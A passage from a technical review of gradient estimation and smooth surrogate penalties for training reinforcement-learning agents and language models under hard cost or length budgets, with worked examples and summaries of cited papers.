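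*Importance Sampling for Option Greeks with Discontinuous Payoffs* proposes making every simulated path land inside the band and correcting for this with weights. This removes the wasted samples but requires a model of the randomness, which most agent developers don't have.

Band estimators can still be much better than the score-function estimator when there are many parameters. In the spending example with one parameter, the score-function estimator needs 2.1 samples. It needs 62 if the agent instead spreads its spending over 20 steps, each with its own mean and independent noise, while the total still has a standard deviation of $1. The number rises because the noise from every step enters the estimate. The $1 band still needs 1.6 samples.

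Peng, Duan and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian*, use this advantage to train a simulated car to follow another safely. They replace the safe-or-unsafe indicator at each step with a smooth curve and differentiate through a model of the car's motion. Their method learned at least five times as fast as a popular method that doesn't use the model. They cite a proof that the smoothed gradient approaches the true one as the curve gets steeper, and recommend a fairly small fixed width for the curve. The proof is about the average gradient, however, and an estimate from a limited number of samples can get worse as the curve steepens.

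These methods don't transfer easily to language models. Ramps and kernels require the derivative of a trajectory's cost with respect to the parameters, which doesn't exist when the model picks discrete tokens. Finite differences would require separate runs for each of billions of parameters.

### Similar attempts with opposite advantages

Group-relative training uses scores but also compares attempts, so the jump can affect it in another way. Suppose a group has two successful attempts, one just within the budget with a return of one, and one just over it with a return of zero. Without division by the standard deviation, their advantages are +½ and −½, and together they contribute half the difference between their scores to the update.

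If the attempts are identical except that one makes an extra call at the last step that exceeds the budget, everything they share cancels out, and the update changes only the decision to make that call.

In the twenty-step example, a pair's score difference is the difference between its two call counts, so a pair with five and six calls contributes −½, while a pair with three and nine contributes −3. At $p = 0.25$, when only feasibility counts, pairs with five and six calls make up 14% of the pairs that straddle the limit but supply only 4.5% of the gradient.

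Language models are a messier case, because answers of similar length can contain completely different text. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, two correct answers of 3,998 and 4,003 tokens may differ from the first sentence onward. Training then makes every choice in the shorter answer more likely and every choice in the longer one less likely, although most of those choices have little to do with the limit. These effects average out over many samples but add noise. A return that changed gradually with length would give the two answers nearly equal advantages and avoid most of this noise.

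This is the best case for Zhang and colleagues' claim in ordinary policy-gradient training, but the events needn't be rare. About 5% of trajectories make five or six calls at $p = 0.5$, and 37% do at $p = 0.25$. The noise from near-limit pairs is therefore likely to matter more once an agent has learned to use most of its budget than at the start, when it nearly always overspends. An answer of 1,000 tokens and one of 7,000 get the same opposite advantages as a near-limit pair, so some of the irrelevant noise would remain even with a gradual return.

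### Critics near the limit

An accurate critic weights each action by its effect on the chance of staying within the budget. Suppose the agent in the example has $b$ expensive calls left and $r$ steps still to come after the current one. Compared with a free call, an expensive call lowers that chance by

$$D = P(\text{exactly } b \text{ calls in the remaining } r \text{ steps}).$$

At $p = 0.5$, $D$ is only 2.2% at the first step. With ten steps left, counting the current one, it is 25% if the agent has five calls left but only 0.2% if it has none, because it will almost certainly overspend anyway. At the last step, $D$ is 100% if no calls are left and zero otherwise. The critic therefore assigns large weights only where one call could easily decide whether the agent overspends.

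The average of $D$ over all trajectories is 2.2% at every step, so each step contributes equally to the feasibility gradient, but the spread of $D$ changes. At the first step, $D$ is 2.2% for every trajectory. At the last step, only the 2.2% of trajectories that have used exactly five calls contribute, and the mean square of $D$ is 45 times as high as at the first.

The remaining noise is concentrated near the limit, as Zhang and colleagues' argument would suggest, but there is far less noise in total. The critic-based estimate of the feasibility gradient needs about 3 samples, compared with 48 when training uses only the final outcome. A high concentration of noise near the limit can therefore be a sign that the critic has removed most of the other noise.

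Near the end of a task, a single call can drop the chance of staying within budget from almost certain to zero, and a neural network trained as a critic may smooth over such an abrupt change. The resulting errors add noise but leave the average gradient correct if the critic's prediction depends only on the history and serves as a baseline for the actual outcome. If the predictions replace the outcome, the errors also bias the gradient in the situations where the decision to spend matters most.

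A critic can also be used to smooth the objective deliberately. Onoda and colleagues describe Short-Horizon Actor-Critic, a robotics method that cuts trajectories short and uses a critic's estimate for the rest. This smooths the objective enough for pathwise gradients to work. Applying the same approach to a budget would need a critic that was accurate about the limit, or the agent would learn to respect a smoothed version of the limit.

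### Verdict for each estimator

| Estimator | What the jump does | Do near-limit trajectories dominate? |
|---|---|---|
| Score function | Its steepness has no direct effect | Only if most feasible successes lie there |
| Group-relative | Similar attempts can get opposite advantages | They add noise, probably more as the agent learns to use its budget |
| Pathwise | Biases the gradient, possibly reversing its sign | No, it ignores them |
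| Finite difference, kernel or steep ramp | Variance grows as the band narrows | Yes |
| Accurate critic | Concentrates the signal where feasibility is undecided | Yes, but with much less noise overall |

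## Three senses in which the problem is ill-conditioned

Zhang and colleagues use "ill-conditioned" for noisy gradient estimates. In optimisation, the word more often describes the shape of the objective. An objective can be flat in some regions and steep in others, so a step size that works in one region fails in another. Its curvature at a single point can also differ greatly between parameter directions. A hard budget can cause all three problems, and each needs a different remedy. For example, more samples reduce the noise but do not change the shape of the objective.

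The shape of the objective can matter even without gradient noise. In *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (2018), Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues trained an agent with exact gradients on a five-by-five grid with a good reward in one corner and a worse one in another. About a quarter of random starting points still led to the worse reward, where the objective was almost flat.

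### Plateaus and a cliff

Suppose again that an agent's spending follows a normal distribution, now with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, its spread. The probability of staying within the budget $B$ is $\Phi(z)$ with $z = (B-\mu)/\sigma$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\varphi$ its density. Differentiating once and twice gives

$$\frac{d}{d\mu}P(F) = -\frac{\varphi(z)}{\sigma}, \qquad \frac{d^2}{d\mu^2}P(F) = -\frac{z\,\varphi(z)}{\sigma^2}.$$

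The slope's magnitude is $0.399/\sigma$ when the mean is at the limit and $0.0044/\sigma$ when it is $3\sigma$ away, a 90-fold difference. Curvature peaks at $0.242/\sigma^2$ when the mean is $\sigma$ from the limit. Halving $\sigma$ doubles the steepest slope, quadruples the greatest curvature, and reduces the slope far from the limit.

| Mean spending above the budget | Slope with a spread of $1 | Slope with a spread of $0.50 |
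|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.399 | 0.798 |
| $1 | 0.242 | 0.108 |
| $2 | 0.054 | 0.00027 |
| $3 | 0.0044 | 0.000000012 |

These slopes make it hard to choose a step size. Gradient ascent adds the gradient times a step size $\eta$ to the parameter. Near a peak with curvature $-h$, each update multiplies the remaining error by $1 - \eta h$, so the error grows if $\eta$ exceeds $2/h$. In the earlier spending example, with a budget of $5 and a spread of $1, $h$ is about 0.066 at the best mean, so the largest usable fixed step is about 30.

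With that step and exact gradients, lowering the mean from $10 to $8 takes almost 20,000 updates, and lowering it from $8 to below $6 takes about 15. If the spread is 50 cents, the largest usable step falls to about 12, and at a mean of $8 each update changes the mean by less than a ten-millionth of a dollar.

The objective is flat only on the overspending side. An agent that spends far too little still gains five percentage points of success per extra dollar. When an agent overspends, the objective is flat and the gradient estimates are also noisy, because at a mean spend of $10 only one trajectory in 3.5 million stays within the budget.

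### Steep and shallow directions

With several parameters, the second derivatives form a matrix called the Hessian. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. The condition number is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, both in absolute value.

Suppose the agent spends $x$ dollars on planning and $y$ on searching, on average, and total spending still has a spread of $1. Only the total matters for the budget. The split affects success slightly, lowering it by $0.001(x-y)^2$, so an imbalance of $5 lowers it by 2.5 percentage points. At the best policy, the curvature is 0.131 along the total and 0.0036 along the split, so the condition number is about 37. With a spread of 50 cents it is about 90, because the limit then makes the objective curve more sharply along the total but hardly changes its curvature along the split.

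A step size that corrects the total in one update reduces the imbalance by only 2.7% per update. At that rate, reducing the imbalance tenfold takes about 83 updates, or 205 with the smaller spread. This problem comes from the choice of parameters. If the agent's parameters were the total and a suitably rescaled imbalance, the condition number would be one.

Language models have very uneven curvature even without a budget. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses an estimate from earlier work that the $k$th largest eigenvalue shrinks roughly like $1/k^2$, so the hundredth would be about 10,000 times smaller than the first. The method it studies adds random noise to a model's weights and moves towards the versions that score best. A worst-case curvature bound would limit the step size to about $5 \times 10^{-7}$, yet training works with steps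 200 to 2,000 times as large. The paper attributes this to random changes falling mostly in nearly flat directions.

Policy gradients are less likely to benefit from this, because their updates don't follow random directions. *Cliff Diving* (Sullivan, Terry and colleagues, 2022) studied 27 standard simulated tasks and found that reward often changed much faster along the gradient than along random directions.

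GRPO's normalisation can add to the unevenness. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) derives the Hessian of a simplified GRPO objective. Each attempt contributes to this Hessian in proportion to its advantage, so a lone success in a group of 64 contributes about eight times as much curvature as a success in an evenly split group, and all of that curvature depends on the text of a single attempt.

### How randomness smooths the cliff

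Randomness turns the jump at the budget limit into a slope about as wide as the spread in spending. As the policy's entropy falls, meaning its choices become less random, the slope gets steeper. Variable prices and tool outputs keep the spread from shrinking to zero, because they still vary when the policy always makes the same choices.

The variation that matters is in how much of the budget an agent uses. An agent that phrases its messages in many ways but always makes six tool calls has high entropy, yet its performance still jumps sharply between budgets of five and six calls. Measures that keep a policy's behaviour varied, such as the looser clipping in *DLER*, help smooth this jump only if they also keep its budget use varied.

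Training on the gate reward can change the spread. When the mean is three spreads above the limit, increasing the spread by a cent raises the feasible share three times as much as lowering the mean by a cent. Near the best mean, the agent is instead rewarded for narrowing its spread, because more predictable spending lets it aim closer to the limit. In the spending example, success within the budget is at most 15.9% with a spread of $1, 19.6% with 50 cents, and 25% with none. The narrower spread makes the cliff steeper just as the agent settles near the limit.

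The cliff is also steeper for longer tasks, because random choices average out over more steps. In the twenty-step example at $p = 0.25$, raising $p$ by one percentage point lowers the feasible share by about 4 points. With 80 steps and a budget of 20 calls, the same increase lowers it by about 8 points.

Ahmed and colleagues tested how the amount of Gaussian noise in simulated robots' actions affected training. On two walking and hopping tasks, the best learning rate was ten times as high with a standard deviation of 1 as with 0.1, and the noisier policies earned two to eight times the final reward. Curvature also fluctuated less during training with more noise. On a third task, HalfCheetah, noise made little difference to curvature or final reward. The benefit of smoothing therefore depends on the task, and none of these tasks had a spending limit.

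### Policy gradients and the heat equation

Wang, Herbert and Gao (2024), in *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods*, describe this smoothing mathematically. Mollification means replacing a rough function with a smooth one that stays close to it. Their analysis covers policies that choose an action from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. If $Q(a)$ is the expected return after action $a$ in a given situation, the policy's expected return there is an average of $Q$ over nearby actions:

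$$u(\mu, \sigma^2) = \int Q(a)\,\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}}\,e^{-(a-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2}\,da.$$

With $t = \sigma^2$, this function satisfies the heat equation, $2\,\partial u/\partial t = \partial^2 u/\partial \mu^2$, which describes how heat spreads along a rod. Here the mean action is the position on the rod and the variance is the elapsed time. The feasibility probability $\Phi((B-\mu)/\sigma)$ is the standard solution for a rod that starts hot on one side of $B$ and cold on the other.

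Heat flow multiplies a ripple of frequency $k$ in $Q$ by $e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2}$, so it removes fine detail first. (The paper omits the factor of one half, which is inconsistent with its own equation.) The smoothed objective is differentiable even if $Q$ is differentiable nowhere.

The heat equation also implies that, in a single situation with $Q$ held fixed, the expected return has no strict local peak at any positive variance, so if training settles on a strict local peak, the policy there must be deterministic. Wang and colleagues note that this guarantee doesn't extend to a whole task, because the gradients from different situations can cancel.

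Most control tasks need a deterministic policy in the end, so training has to reduce the policy's variance. Wang and colleagues compare this to running the heat equation backwards, which is an ill-posed problem: a solution may not exist, may not be unique, or may change abruptly when the data change slightly. Running the equation backwards multiplies a ripple of wavenumber $k$ by $e^{+k^2\sigma^2/2}$, where $\sigma$ is the spread. With a spread of $1, a ripple repeating every $1.26 grows about 270,000-fold, so a tiny error in the smoothed function becomes a huge error in the reconstruction. They prove that an arbitrarily small change to the smoothed function can leave the backward equation with no solution. They conclude that policy gradients are "inherently ill-posed when reducing the variance".

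This conclusion is too strong. Training samples fresh trajectories at each new variance, so it measures the less smoothed objective directly instead of reconstructing it from the smoother one. The small change used in the proof also has a kink. Functions smoothed by Gaussian noise have no kinks, so a Gaussian policy could never produce the altered objective. The theorem does show that a heavily smoothed objective is a poor guide to the sharp one. A policy that does well with very random actions may do badly when its actions become less random.

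A hard budget is also much simpler than the jagged objectives from chaotic physics that most worry Wang and colleagues. As the variance falls, those objectives can develop countless local peaks, while the feasibility probability only becomes steeper around one fixed limit.

Their experiments show that both too little and too much randomness can hurt. They trained a simulated one-legged robot to stand, using standard deviations of 0.005, 0.05, 0.5 and 5, with five runs each. Training was stable at the two middle values and failed at the extremes. In another experiment, they began training a simulated two-propeller drone from the optimal balancing policy. Its return collapsed after one round of training and never recovered. Their explanation is that the optimum is a spike so narrow that the smoothing erased it. Every update also had a fixed length, even where the true gradient was close to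 zero, so noise may have contributed to the drop.

*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) derives a similar trade-off for training that perturbs a model's parameters instead of its actions. Larger perturbations are easier to distinguish from noise in the measured rewards but lose more to curvature.

### Natural gradients and trust regions

A common reply is that much of this ill-conditioning comes from how the policy is parameterized and that better update rules remove it. The natural gradient is $F^{-1}\nabla J$, where $F = \mathbb{E}[s\,s^\top]$ is the Fisher information matrix, the average outer product of the score with itself. For a small parameter change $\Delta$, $\frac12\Delta^\top F\Delta$ approximates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the policy's behaviour has changed. The natural gradient therefore measures the size of an update by how much it changes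 behaviour. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes, invertible linear rescaling of the parameters doesn't change its direction. The natural gradient thus removes the part of the uneven curvature that comes from badly scaled parameters.

Dividing the gradient by the Fisher information can also remove some plateaus. Language models choose tokens through a softmax function, which turns numbers called logits into probabilities. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that the gradient with respect to a logit is proportional to that action's probability, so training makes little progress when a good action is very unlikely. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes problems in which this slows learning exponentially or worse, even with exact gradients. If an agent makes a single yes-or-no choice and succeeds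 with probability $q$, the gradient and the Fisher information are both $q(1-q)$, so their ratio is one however small $q$ is, and the plateau disappears.

The natural gradient doesn't remove the plateau in the twenty-step example, because the plateau exists where feasible successes are rare, and redefining the parameters doesn't make them more common. The Fisher information is $20p(1-p)$, which is 5 at $p = 0.5$ and 3.75 at $p = 0.75$. Moving from 0.5 to 0.75 makes the ordinary gradient about 2,700 times smaller and the natural gradient about 2,000 times smaller. In the Gaussian case, the natural gradient makes each update proportional to the spread, so halving the spread no longer requires a new step size. An update three spreads above the limit is still 90 times smaller than one at the limit.

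A trust region instead limits how far each update can change the policy. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) maximises an approximation of the expected return while keeping the average KL divergence below a limit $\delta$. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this approximation matches the true objective only to first order, so it is reliable only for small policy changes.

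A trust region offers strong protection against the cliff if it tightly bounds the KL divergence between the old and new distributions of whole trajectories. By Pinsker's inequality, if that divergence is $\delta$, the probability of any event changes by at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$. With $\delta = 0.01$, one update can change the feasible share by at most about 7 percentage points, however sharp the budget limit. But TRPO averages the divergence over steps, while the divergence of a whole trajectory is the sum over its steps. An average of 0.01 over 20 steps adds up to 0.2, which raises the bound to 32 points. Over thousands of tokens, a limit on the divergence at each token may offer little protection.

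With exact gradients, a trust-region method can also cross the plateau, because the length of its updates doesn't depend on the size of the gradient. In the twenty-step example with $\delta = 0.01$ per trajectory, about 17 updates would take the agent from $p = 0.75$ to $p = 0.5$. But at the start, estimating the update direction from samples takes about 1.1 million trajectories. The lower bound of $(1-q)/q$ on the relative variance holds for every choice of parameters, so multiplying the estimate by a fixed matrix, including $F^{-1}$, can't reduce the relative variance below that bound. With fewer samples, the batch may contain no feasible success, and even if it does contain one, a full-length step on the plateau goes mostly in a random direction.

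These methods also have practical limits. *On the Global Optimum Convergence of Momentum-based Policy Gradient* (2021) notes that a common assumption behind natural-gradient theory fails when a softmax policy becomes nearly deterministic, because the Fisher matrix then has eigenvalues close to zero. According to *Beyond Euclidean Clipping* (2026), TRPO's constrained optimisation requires a lot of computation and is hard to scale. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and GRPO therefore use clipping as a substitute that needs less computation. In *Beyond Softmax and Entropy*, Labbi, Tiapkin and colleagues (2026) replace the softmax with a different function, which reduces the worst-case number of samples from exponential to polynomial.

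### Measured cliffs and curvature

Sullivan and colleagues looked for cliffs by estimating the gradient from a million steps of experience and then measuring the reward at points in that direction. In almost every task, the reward sometimes held steady or rose briefly and then dropped sharply. Games with rare rewards mostly had flat or very noisy surfaces instead. In Montezuma's Revenge, one of these games, the standard deviation of the return averaged more than five times its mean.

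They then resumed training from 12 policies near cliffs and 12 others. A2C, an older policy-gradient method without clipping, lost 0.3% to 8.5% of its reward near cliffs across all eight combinations of settings. Away from cliffs, it gained reward in seven of the eight. PPO's average reward never changed by more than 0.4% in either group, so PPO may have avoided the cliffs only by changing the policy very little.

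Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, used PPO to train a simulated robot arm to reach targets, resetting the standard deviation $\sigma$ of its actions every 500 updates. As $\sigma$ fell, the size of the gradient grew slightly faster than $1/\sigma$, and the largest Hessian eigenvalue grew roughly like $1/\sigma^2$. These are the same powers as in the budget example, but the task had no budget. The score of a Gaussian policy grows like $1/\sigma$ whatever the return looks like, and the measurements came from batches of samples, so some of the growth is noise rather than a steeper objective.

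They also tested a remedy, shrinking the learning rate in proportion to $\sigma^2$, on a simulated four-legged robot walking on ground whose friction kept changing. Ordinary PPO eventually collapsed. The smaller learning rate prevented the collapse, but the reward stalled slightly above 2,000, while other methods reached about 4,000. Preserving more randomness, by keeping $\sigma$ higher on a schedule copied from one of the better methods, kept training stable and matched that method's results.

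Finding a language model's largest Hessian eigenvalue directly takes too much compute. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* (2026) tracks a measure that needs less, in models of up to 7 billion parameters, but only in training stages before reinforcement learning. In *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, Melo, Abate and Gal (2025) estimate curvature during reinforcement learning from the model's last layer alone. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with five times the usual learning rate and one-twelfth the usual batch size. GRPO, Dr. GRPO and REINFORCE all collapsed, and their estimated policy changes, $\frac12\Delta^\top F\Delta$, were large and abrupt.

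That quantity combines curvature with the square of the step, so a fivefold higher learning rate alone could raise it 25-fold, and large values don't show that the objective had become more sharply curved. Melo and colleagues also ran a version with the same high learning rate that masked out the tokens predicted to change the policy or the objective too much. This version removed at most about 8% of tokens and didn't collapse. It needed 30 times fewer attempts than GRPO at its usual settings to reach the same accuracy on the training benchmark, and 9 times fewer on a set of eight others. The reward was for correct answers, with no penalty for length, so training can become this unstable even without a jump in reward at a budget limit.

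## Smooth penalties and the error they introduce

A smooth surrogate replaces the sudden drop in return at the budget with a gradual decline. Zhang and colleagues prefer to train on one because its gradient is easier to estimate. But a surrogate is a different objective, so the policy that maximises it may succeed within the budget less often, or ignore the budget altogether.

### Fixed formulas

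Most surrogates depend on the normalised cost $c = C/B$, which equals one at the budget. In the table, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the logistic sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from zero to one, and $(x)_+$ is the larger of $x$ and zero. All the formulas except the multiplicative sigmoid come from Lamb and colleagues, who adapted some of them from earlier work.

| Surrogate | Return | Success at the budget | Success at twice the budget | Failure at twice the budget |
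|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear cost | $S - \min(1, c/2)$ | 0.50 | 0 | −1 |
| DAPO's ramp | $S - \frac12\min(1, (c-1)_+)$ | 1 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Additive sigmoid | $S - \sigma(2(c-1))$ | 0.50 | 0.12 | −0.88 |
| Sigmoid past the budget | $S + 1 - 2\sigma(2(c-1)_+)$ | 1 | 0.24 | −0.76 |
| Exponential decay | $S\,e^{-2(c-1)_+}$ | 1 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Multiplicative sigmoid | $S\,\big(1 - \sigma(2(c-1))\big)$ | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0 |

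The ramp began in *DAPO* as a penalty on long answers. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1. The penalty is zero up to 16,384 tokens and grows linearly to 1 at 20,480, where generation stops. Adding it raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 38% to 41%. Lamb and colleagues start the ramp at the budget and end it at twice the budget. They halve the maximum penalty because their task reward runs from 0 to 1 instead of −1 to 1. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains an agent to write database queries, also uses a maximum penalty of one half, but its ramp runs from 6,000 to 8,000 tokens. DAPO's penalty reaches its maximum at the token limit, while Lamb and colleagues' version lets an agent aim slightly past its budget for a small penalty.

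In *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025), Arora and Zanette multiply the task reward by $1 - \alpha\,\sigma\big((L - m)/d\big)$, where $L$ is the answer's length. Here $m$ and $d$ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of correct answers to the same problem, as *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) explains. With $\alpha$ below one, every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one. The formula has no fixed budget, so as answers get shorter the mean falls too, and the reward keeps favouring shorter answers. *Think Right* (2025) also rewards only correct answers, using a sigmoid centred on the median length with a width of one tenth of the median. It added the sigmoid after a plain preference for short answers had drastically reduced both length and accuracy.

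Additive penalties also rank failures by cost. Zhang and colleagues subtract a multiple of the cost, rescaled so that, of always using the small model and always using the large one, the cheaper option scores zero and the more expensive scores one. They warn that if every attempt in a group fails, GRPO may reinforce the cheapest failure and drift towards always choosing the small model. Their method counters this by also comparing each attempt with a known good trajectory. Under a multiplicative penalty, all failures score zero, so a group of failures has no effect. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) notes that training with an earlier method, Short-RL, was more stable when only correct answers were penalised for length, and calls the reason an open question. A drift towards cheap failures could partly explain it.

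### Which way each surrogate pushes

In the twenty-step example at $p = 0.5$, 98% of trajectories overspend, so training should lower $p$. The table gives each objective's gradient at this point and the number of trajectories at which the noise, without a baseline, equals the gradient. The last two columns show where the agent would end up if trained with exact gradients.

| Objective | Gradient at $p = 0.5$ | Samples needed | Resulting $p$ | Feasible success |
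|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard gate | −0.025 | 209 | 0.19 | 13.6% |
| Multiplicative sigmoid | −0.064 | 24 | 0.26 | 11.1% |
| Exponential decay | −0.107 | 24 | 0.25 | 11.5% |
| Sigmoid past the budget | −0.199 | 31 | 0.19 | 13.6% |
| Linear cost | 0 | – | 0.5, but unstable | 0.5% |
| DAPO's ramp | +0.005 | about 54,000 | towards 1 | towards 0% |
| Additive sigmoid | +0.021 | about 3,600 | towards 1 | towards 0% |

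The ramp and the additive sigmoid train an agent that already overspends to spend more. Each extra expensive call adds five percentage points to the chance of success, which alone gives a gradient of +0.25 that an additive penalty has to outweigh. At $p = 0.5$ the agent typically makes about ten calls, and at that point both penalties have nearly stopped growing. An eleventh call adds 0.036 to the additive sigmoid, less than the 0.05 gained in success, and adds nothing to the ramp. The same call adds 0.072 to the sigmoid past the budget, which is enough to make the gradient negative.

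Under the ramp, the best policy in this example is to make all 20 calls. That policy always succeeds and incurs the maximum penalty of 0.5, so its expected return is 0.5, compared with 0.175 for the best policy near the budget. The multiplicative surrogates don't have this problem, because credit for a success keeps shrinking faster than extra calls make success more likely.

The signs of these gradients depend heavily on the weights, and also on the starting value of $p$. Raising the ramp's height from 0.50 to 0.51 would make its gradient negative, and multiplying the additive sigmoid by 1.1 would do the same to the sigmoid's gradient. If $p$ starts just below 0.497, the original ramp lowers it to 0.24, where 12% of attempts are feasible successes. If $p$ starts below about 0.48, the additive sigmoid reduces expensive calls almost to zero. Even the sigmoid past the budget pushes the agent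 towards 20 calls if $p$ starts above about 0.62.

The example also makes overspending unusually attractive, because success keeps improving up to 20 calls. If success stopped improving after ten, the gradients would be −0.120 for the ramp and −0.104 for the additive sigmoid. The calculation is therefore no evidence that these penalties fail on real tasks, which would have to be tested in training experiments. It does show that smoothness alone doesn't guarantee the right direction, since the additive and multiplicative sigmoids use the same curve but push in opposite directions. A low sample count isn't an advantage in itself either, because the 24 samples give a good estimate of the surrogate's gradient, not the hard objective's.

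*DARTS* (2026) reports that enlarging DAPO's length penalty lowered performance on downstream tasks by 2% to 7%.

### Drawing the budget at random

A multiplicative surrogate is the gate reward averaged over an unknown budget. Suppose a developer draws the budget $\tilde B$ at random and doesn't tell the agent. A success with cost $C$ then earns, on average,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{C \le \tilde B\}\big] = P(\tilde B \ge C),$$

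which falls gradually as $C$ rises if $\tilde B$ has a continuous distribution. A uniform distribution gives a straight line and a logistic one gives the multiplicative sigmoid. Exponential decay corresponds to the stated budget plus an exponentially distributed extra allowance that averages half the budget. For a user whose limits really do vary in this way, the surrogate introduces no error.

The developer can draw one budget per attempt or average the return over all budgets. Averaging is less noisy, needing 24 samples instead of 42 with exponential decay at $p = 0.5$.

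*Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization* (Qi, Liu et al., 2025) applies this idea to models that must answer whenever they are interrupted. The model thinks for up to 8,000 tokens and writes four short answers, from the first 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens of its thinking. The return is the average correctness of these answers, weighted by the probability of each budget. If the model stays correct once it has found the solution, the return equals the probability that the budget is at least as long as the thinking it needed. Each token gets credit only for answers that come after it, which roughly identifies the stretch of thinking that solved the problem.

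A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with random budgets on about 40,000 mathematics problems did better than one trained with GRPO at every thinking budget. Part of this gain came from a better baseline and separate training for the short answers, since a version with both that scored only the full 8,000 tokens also beat GRPO. When Qi and colleagues changed only the thinking objective and kept GRPO's kind of baseline, scoring at several budgets improved accuracy and shortened the thinking. Two length penalties on correct answers, one of them Arora and Zanette's, also shortened it, but they lowered accuracy and made training unstable.

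Like truncation with partial credit, this method scores unfinished work, so a model can do well without learning to stop. That suits a service that interrupts the model anyway, but is less suitable for an agent whose half-finished actions have no value.

Random budgets don't smooth the return if the agent can see them. Lamb and colleagues draw a budget for each group of attempts and state it in the prompt, so every attempt in a group faces the same limit and the gate reward still jumps at that limit. However, the agent can learn from successes under generous budgets and may carry some of that skill over to tight ones. Hiding the budget makes the return smooth but prevents the agent from adapting to the limit it faces.

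A budget curriculum changes the distribution as training proceeds. Rahman, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking*, sort problems into difficulty groups and track the model's success rate $\rho_k$ on group $k$. They draw budgets around a mean of

$$\mu_k = \mu_k^{(0)}(1 - \alpha\rho_k) + \beta(1 - \rho_k)\,b_{\max},$$

where $\mu_k^{(0)}$ is the starting mean, $b_{\max}$ is the largest budget, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ lie between zero and one. While the model always fails, the mean is $\mu_k^{(0)} + \beta b_{\max}$. It shrinks to $\mu_k^{(0)}(1-\alpha)$ as the success rate approaches one. Feasible successes are therefore less rare at the start, and the limit tightens only once the model can cope.

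The method also samples problems in proportion to $\rho_k(1-\rho_k)$, the variance of a zero-or-one reward, which favours problems with mixed outcomes. Rahman and colleagues report up to 8.3% better accuracy than Qi and colleagues' method under tight budgets, and 34% fewer tokens than unconstrained reasoning. They also changed the reward, the baseline and how the model receives its budget, so these figures don't show the effect of the curriculum alone.

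### Removing the jump and ranking overspenders

Smooth surrogates usually remove the jump at the budget and give overspending trajectories different returns depending on how far they went over. The second effect probably matters more for score-function training, because the estimator's noise depends mostly on how many trajectories carry a useful signal, and the steepness of the jump doesn't directly affect that noise.

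The twenty-step example can separate the two effects. Softening only the edge, so that seven or more calls still earn nothing, lowered the number of samples needed at $p = 0.5$ from 209 to 89. If a feasible success instead keeps full credit and an overspending success gets half of the exponential-decay credit, the return still drops abruptly, from 1 at five calls to 0.34 at six, but seven calls now score better than twelve. This version needs 39 samples. Using exponential decay in full removes the rest of the jump and lowers the number to 24.

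Calls come in whole numbers, so every return in this example changes in steps. A developer who wants the ranking could use a few fixed penalty levels just as well.

Ranking also helps group-relative training. Lamb and colleagues split the advantage into parts for success, for overspending at all, and for the size of the overspend. If every attempt in a group overspends, a fixed penalty of any size cancels out, and only the size of the overspend separates attempts with the same outcome. With groups of 8 at $p = 0.5$, 96% of groups give no signal under the gate, compared with fewer than 1% under exponential decay. In nearly all of that remaining 1%, every attempt fails.

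The ramp penalty reaches its maximum at ten calls, so it doesn't distinguish between trajectories that make ten or more. At $p = 0.75$, that is more than 99% of them. Exponential decay still penalizes 16 calls more than 14, and at this value of $p$ it requires about 21 samples, compared with 1.1 million for the gate.

Removing the jump still reduces the noise from similar attempts on either side of the limit, and pathwise estimators can't do without it.

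### A bound on the error

For a multiplicative surrogate, the distance from the hard objective depends on how many trajectories lie near the budget. Replace the gate with a logistic step of width $w$, so that a success with cost $C$ earns $\sigma((B-C)/w)$. If the cost has probability density $f$ with peak $f_{\max}$, and $S$ is at most one, then

$$|J_{\text{smooth}} - J_{\text{hard}}| \;\le\; \int f(C)\,\Big|\mathbf{1}\{C \le B\} - \sigma\Big(\frac{B-C}{w}\Big)\Big|\,dC \;\le\; 2 f_{\max}\int_0^\infty \frac{dx}{1+e^{x/w}} \;=\; 2w\ln 2\; f_{\max}.$$

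The smoothed step gives too little credit just below the budget and too much just above it. The area between the smoothed and hard steps is $w \ln 2$ on each side, and the density is at most $f_{\max}$, so the error from each side is at most $f_{\max} w \ln 2$. The two errors have opposite signs, so the total error has the same bound. If the error is at most $\varepsilon$ for every policy under consideration, the policy that maximises the surrogate is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best policy under the hard budget.

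If spending is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one dollar and the smoothing width is 10 cents, the error bound is 5.5 percentage points. The true error is usually much smaller because the errors above and below the budget partly cancel. Here, smoothing changes the probability of staying within the budget by at most about 0.4 percentage points.

The bound gets worse as the policy becomes more predictable. If the spread narrows to 10 cents, $f_{\max}$ is ten times as high and the bound rises to 55 points. This narrowing is a risk near the end of training, when an agent benefits from predictable spending. An agent that always spends exactly its budget would get only half credit from the logistic step. To keep the bound constant, the width must shrink with the spread.

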